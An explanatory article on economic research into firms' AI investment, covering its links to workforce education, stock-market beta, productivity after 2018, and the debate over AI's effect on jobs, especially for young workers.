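
### Who works at companies that invest in AI

Babina and colleagues found that companies invested more in AI if they already had many highly educated workers and many trained in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). As these companies invested, the shares of their workers with undergraduate and graduate degrees rose, and more workers had STEM backgrounds and IT skills.

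Babina and colleagues also report that junior employees came to make up a larger share of the companies' workforce, while middle managers and senior staff made up a smaller share. One possible reason is that AI predictions let junior staff make decisions they once had to pass up to a manager.

The number of managers can rise even as their share of the staff falls. Suppose a company grows from 1,000 to 1,180 employees, roughly the extra growth that the first AI study linked to one standard deviation more AI investment. If middle managers fall from 20 to 19 percent of the staff, their number still rises from 200 to 224.

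In publicizing the paper, Columbia Business School said that companies investing in AI were not seeing workers displaced. That is fair for workers as a group, but the share of jobs held by people without a degree shrank. It is uncertain how much of this change AI caused, because companies with educated workforces were the most likely to invest in AI, and some may have been moving toward even more educated staff anyway.

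### AI and the risk of a company's shares

In *Artificial Intelligence and Firms' Systematic Risk* (2023), Babina, Fedyk and colleagues asked whether AI changes how much a company's shares move with the stock market. They measured this with beta. When the market rises or falls by 10 percent, a share with a beta of 1 tends to move by 10 percent, and a share with a beta of 1.05 by 10.5 percent. Investors can't avoid this risk by owning many different shares, so in standard theory they expect a higher return for bearing it, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money.

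AI could have raised or lowered a company's beta. Better predictions might help a company adjust to changing markets, which would lower its beta. But beta might rise if many companies relied on the same data and cloud providers, or if investors bought and sold AI companies as a group. It might also rise if AI gave companies growth options, which are chances to expand that they can take when conditions are good. For example, a bank that has built an AI system for one kind of loan might later extend it to others.

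Babina and colleagues compared each U.S. public company's change in beta from 2010 to 2018 with the change in its share of AI workers, then repeated the comparison for different kinds of trading days.

| Days used to measure beta | Rise in beta for one standard deviation more AI investment |
|---|---|
| All days | 0.05 |
| Market return above its median | 0.08 |
| Market return below its median | 0.04 |
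| More AI news than the median | 0.07 |
| Less AI news than the median | 0.03 |

The overall rise in beta is small. If investors expect shares to return 5 percentage points a year more than safe assets, an extra 0.05 of beta raises the annual return they require from the company by 0.25 percentage points. Most of the added risk was also on the upside, which investors mind least.

Babina and colleagues think growth options are the best explanation, because these options are worth most when markets are rising or AI is advancing. The companies' shares also began to move more like those of other growth companies, whose prices depend heavily on future profits. Spending on robotics, other information technology, and research and development had no similar link with beta.

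The team tested several other explanations. Companies with high betas in 2010 were not more likely to invest in AI later, so the risk probably did not come first. Changes in debt did not explain the result either. The betas of AI-investing companies rose by about the same amount when the researchers removed those companies from the market index. This is good evidence that the increase did not come merely from investors trading AI companies as a group, which would have made their shares move more with each other than with the rest of the market. However, a wave of optimism about technology could lift other shares too.

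Total volatility, meaning how much a company's share price moves for any reason, did not change significantly. Company-specific volatility seems to have fallen enough to offset the rise in beta, although that fall was not statistically significant in every test. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Intelligence Makes Firm Operating Performance Less Volatile* that sales, earnings and cash flows fluctuated less at companies that invested more in AI.

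In the theories that Babina and colleagues draw on, a company's beta falls again once it has turned its opportunities into working products. Their data on AI investment end in 2018, too early to show whether that happened.

### Why measures of AI disagree

In *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a review of the data and the evidence, Babina (2026) argues that researchers' conclusions can depend on which of the many available measures of AI in companies they use. Datasets differ in whether they cover the invention of AI or its use, and in whether they cover what a company builds itself or what it buys. Others measure what investors believe about a company's AI, which may differ from what the company is doing.

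Depending on the measure, a researcher could classify the same company as a heavy user of AI or as one that uses none. For example, an insurer with no AI patents might buy a chatbot subscription for every employee. A patent count would miss this, and so would Babina's own measure if the insurer had no AI specialists. Its spending records would show the purchase, and its share price might jump on the announcement even if the staff hardly used the chatbot.

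Surveys have a similar problem. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, about 35 to 40 percent of U.S. workers said they used AI on the job, while the main survey of U.S. businesses put adoption at only 5 to 7 percent. The bank attributes the gap mostly to survey design. For example, a manager might say no to a question about AI in production while the staff use it to write emails. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69 percent of firms were actively using AI.

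### Productivity gains after 2018

The first AI study found no productivity gain by 2018, though the team said one might still come. That gain now seems to have appeared. In August 2026, Babina, He and Jiang reported in *Canaries in the Gold Mine* that AI investment was associated with faster productivity growth in recent years, but not over the previous decade. Their new measure still counts workers with AI skills, which now range from machine learning to generative AI and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks).

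Long (2026) gives the main figures in *Fact of the Week*, a summary for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. From 2018 to 2024, one standard deviation more AI investment was associated with 6.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker, or roughly one extra point a year. Total factor productivity, the output for given amounts of labor and capital, grew by 7.5 points more.

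The new way of counting AI workers probably doesn't explain why the result changed, because it also shows no gain in the earlier decade. AI improved a great deal after 2018, which may be part of the reason. Companies also needed time; in an account for the Smith School, Babina says the gains "build gradually over several years."

Babina, He and Jiang attribute the gains to organization capital, the lasting knowledge that a company holds in its systems, data and ways of working. For example, if a repair company records what its best technician knows about common faults in a shared database, the knowledge stays when the technician leaves. In Babina's earlier research on start-ups, by contrast, much of the valuable knowledge was in employees' heads, and they could take it with them.

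Company accounts rarely show this kind of knowledge, so the team looked for it in workers' descriptions of their jobs. They classified 58 percent of AI jobs as building organization capital, compared with 31 percent of other jobs. In the repair company, this group would presumably include the person who designs the database but not a technician who only looks up faults.

The share among AI jobs rose from about half in 2010 to nearly two-thirds in 2024, but stayed around one-third among other jobs. A general change in how people write resumes would probably have raised both. But AI specialists may be more inclined than other workers to describe their work as building something lasting.

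Productivity gains were concentrated in the AI jobs that build organization capital, as expected under this explanation. The gains were also especially large at companies that started with less organization capital. Babina concludes that companies get the most from AI when they use it to redesign how they work or to preserve what they know, and less when they only automate single tasks.

The team also tested other explanations. A company might raise its productivity by buying a more efficient competitor that happens to employ AI workers, or raise its sales per U.S. worker by moving jobs abroad. According to Long, acquisitions, offshoring, earlier productivity trends, the pandemic and other shocks to particular industries do not explain the result. Good management is harder to rule out as a common cause, as it was in the first AI study.

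Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found gains in labor productivity, largest in finance and high-skill services. But nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years.

The difference may come from how deeply companies use AI. In a later version of their paper, Baslandze and colleagues suggest that adopting AI mostly means renting it, because the typical firm adds little capital of its own. The companies with the largest gains in Babina's study were building something themselves. She and her co-authors treat these companies as an early sign of what AI could do more widely, so the companies' results are a poor guide to what the average firm has gained so far.

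### The argument over jobs

Higher sales per worker can come from selling more or from employing fewer people, so the productivity results do not show how AI affects jobs. Babina has been publicly optimistic about AI's effect on jobs. She had earlier predicted that people would stay important for innovation, which fits her view that human capital is its main source.

Babina was blunter in June 2026, when she said at a New York Fed conference on innovation that there was no systematic evidence that AI was taking jobs. She based her view on the research she had just reviewed, and said that "fearmongering about AI taking jobs" bothered her a lot, according to Pizzolato (2026) in *Are fears of AI taking jobs overblown?* Pizzolato also reports that the chief executives of companies such as Block and Bolt had named AI as a driving force behind their layoffs.

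Systematic evidence would show a pattern across many companies or workers. A few announcements are weaker evidence, partly because an executive who has hired too many people may prefer to blame AI.

The best-known evidence of such a pattern comes from a Stanford study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from ADP, a payroll processor, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. The title compares young workers to the canaries that coal miners once took underground because the birds would be the first to suffer from poisonous gas. Babina, He and Jiang adapted the title for companies that may be the first to benefit from AI.

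Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do or help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in data to July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

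The gap came mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to support their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Some of the difference between occupations began before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap also shrinks when they adjust for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. But it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology companies and computer jobs. AI is a plausible cause of at least part of the gap, but how much is unknown.

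The same study, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, supports Babina's broader point because it found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4 percent. "Fearmongering" is a fair description of claims that such losses have already happened, but not of concern about young people looking for their first job.

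### How companies can grow while some workers lose out

Babina's studies compare companies, whereas the Stanford study compares occupations and age groups. A company with 1,000 employees might have 50 who are under 26 and in jobs highly exposed to AI. If that group shrinks by 11 percent while the rest of the workforce grows by 6 percent, the company loses about 6 young workers and gains 57 others. It has grown, possibly without dismissing anyone, but has fewer openings for new graduates.

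A company's growth can also come at its competitors' expense. If a company that uses AI adds 10 jobs by winning customers from competitors that then cut 15, a comparison of companies will link AI to growth even though total employment fell by 5 jobs. The first AI study's industry figures make this less likely for listed companies in the 2010s, but they can't rule it out for the years since.

The technology has also changed since the period covered by the workforce paper, which found that junior employees became a larger share of staff. Companies then mainly needed people to build AI systems or work with their predictions, whereas generative AI can do some beginners' tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that it replaces the written-down knowledge taught in formal education more easily than it replaces experience. If so, a degree may protect a new graduate less than it did in the 2010s.

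Newer studies comparing companies do not all agree. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked the AI spending of 21,559 U.S. firms to records of their workers. After adopting AI, the heaviest spenders increased employment by roughly 10 percent and entry-level employment by 12 percent. Employment did not change significantly at firms that spent little. This fits Babina's results and suggests that the heaviest users of AI are not the firms shutting out entry-level workers. However, some firms may buy more AI because they already expect to grow. The spending data also come from customers of Ramp, the payments company where two of the three researchers work.

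Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that only 2 percent of firms reduced employment because of AI. But employment tended to fall at firms that used AI in more business functions or invested more in it for their operations. Job losses could therefore become more common as companies move from occasional use of AI to reorganizing their work around it, a change that Babina associates with the largest productivity gains.

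Babina's review covers what has happened so far. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, accepts much the same evidence but draws a more cautious lesson about what might happen next. In September 2026 he said that AI had not yet had a material effect on the labor market, but that governments and businesses should prepare now for job losses, according to Campbell (2026), in *Barr*. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7 percent over three years, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5 percent.
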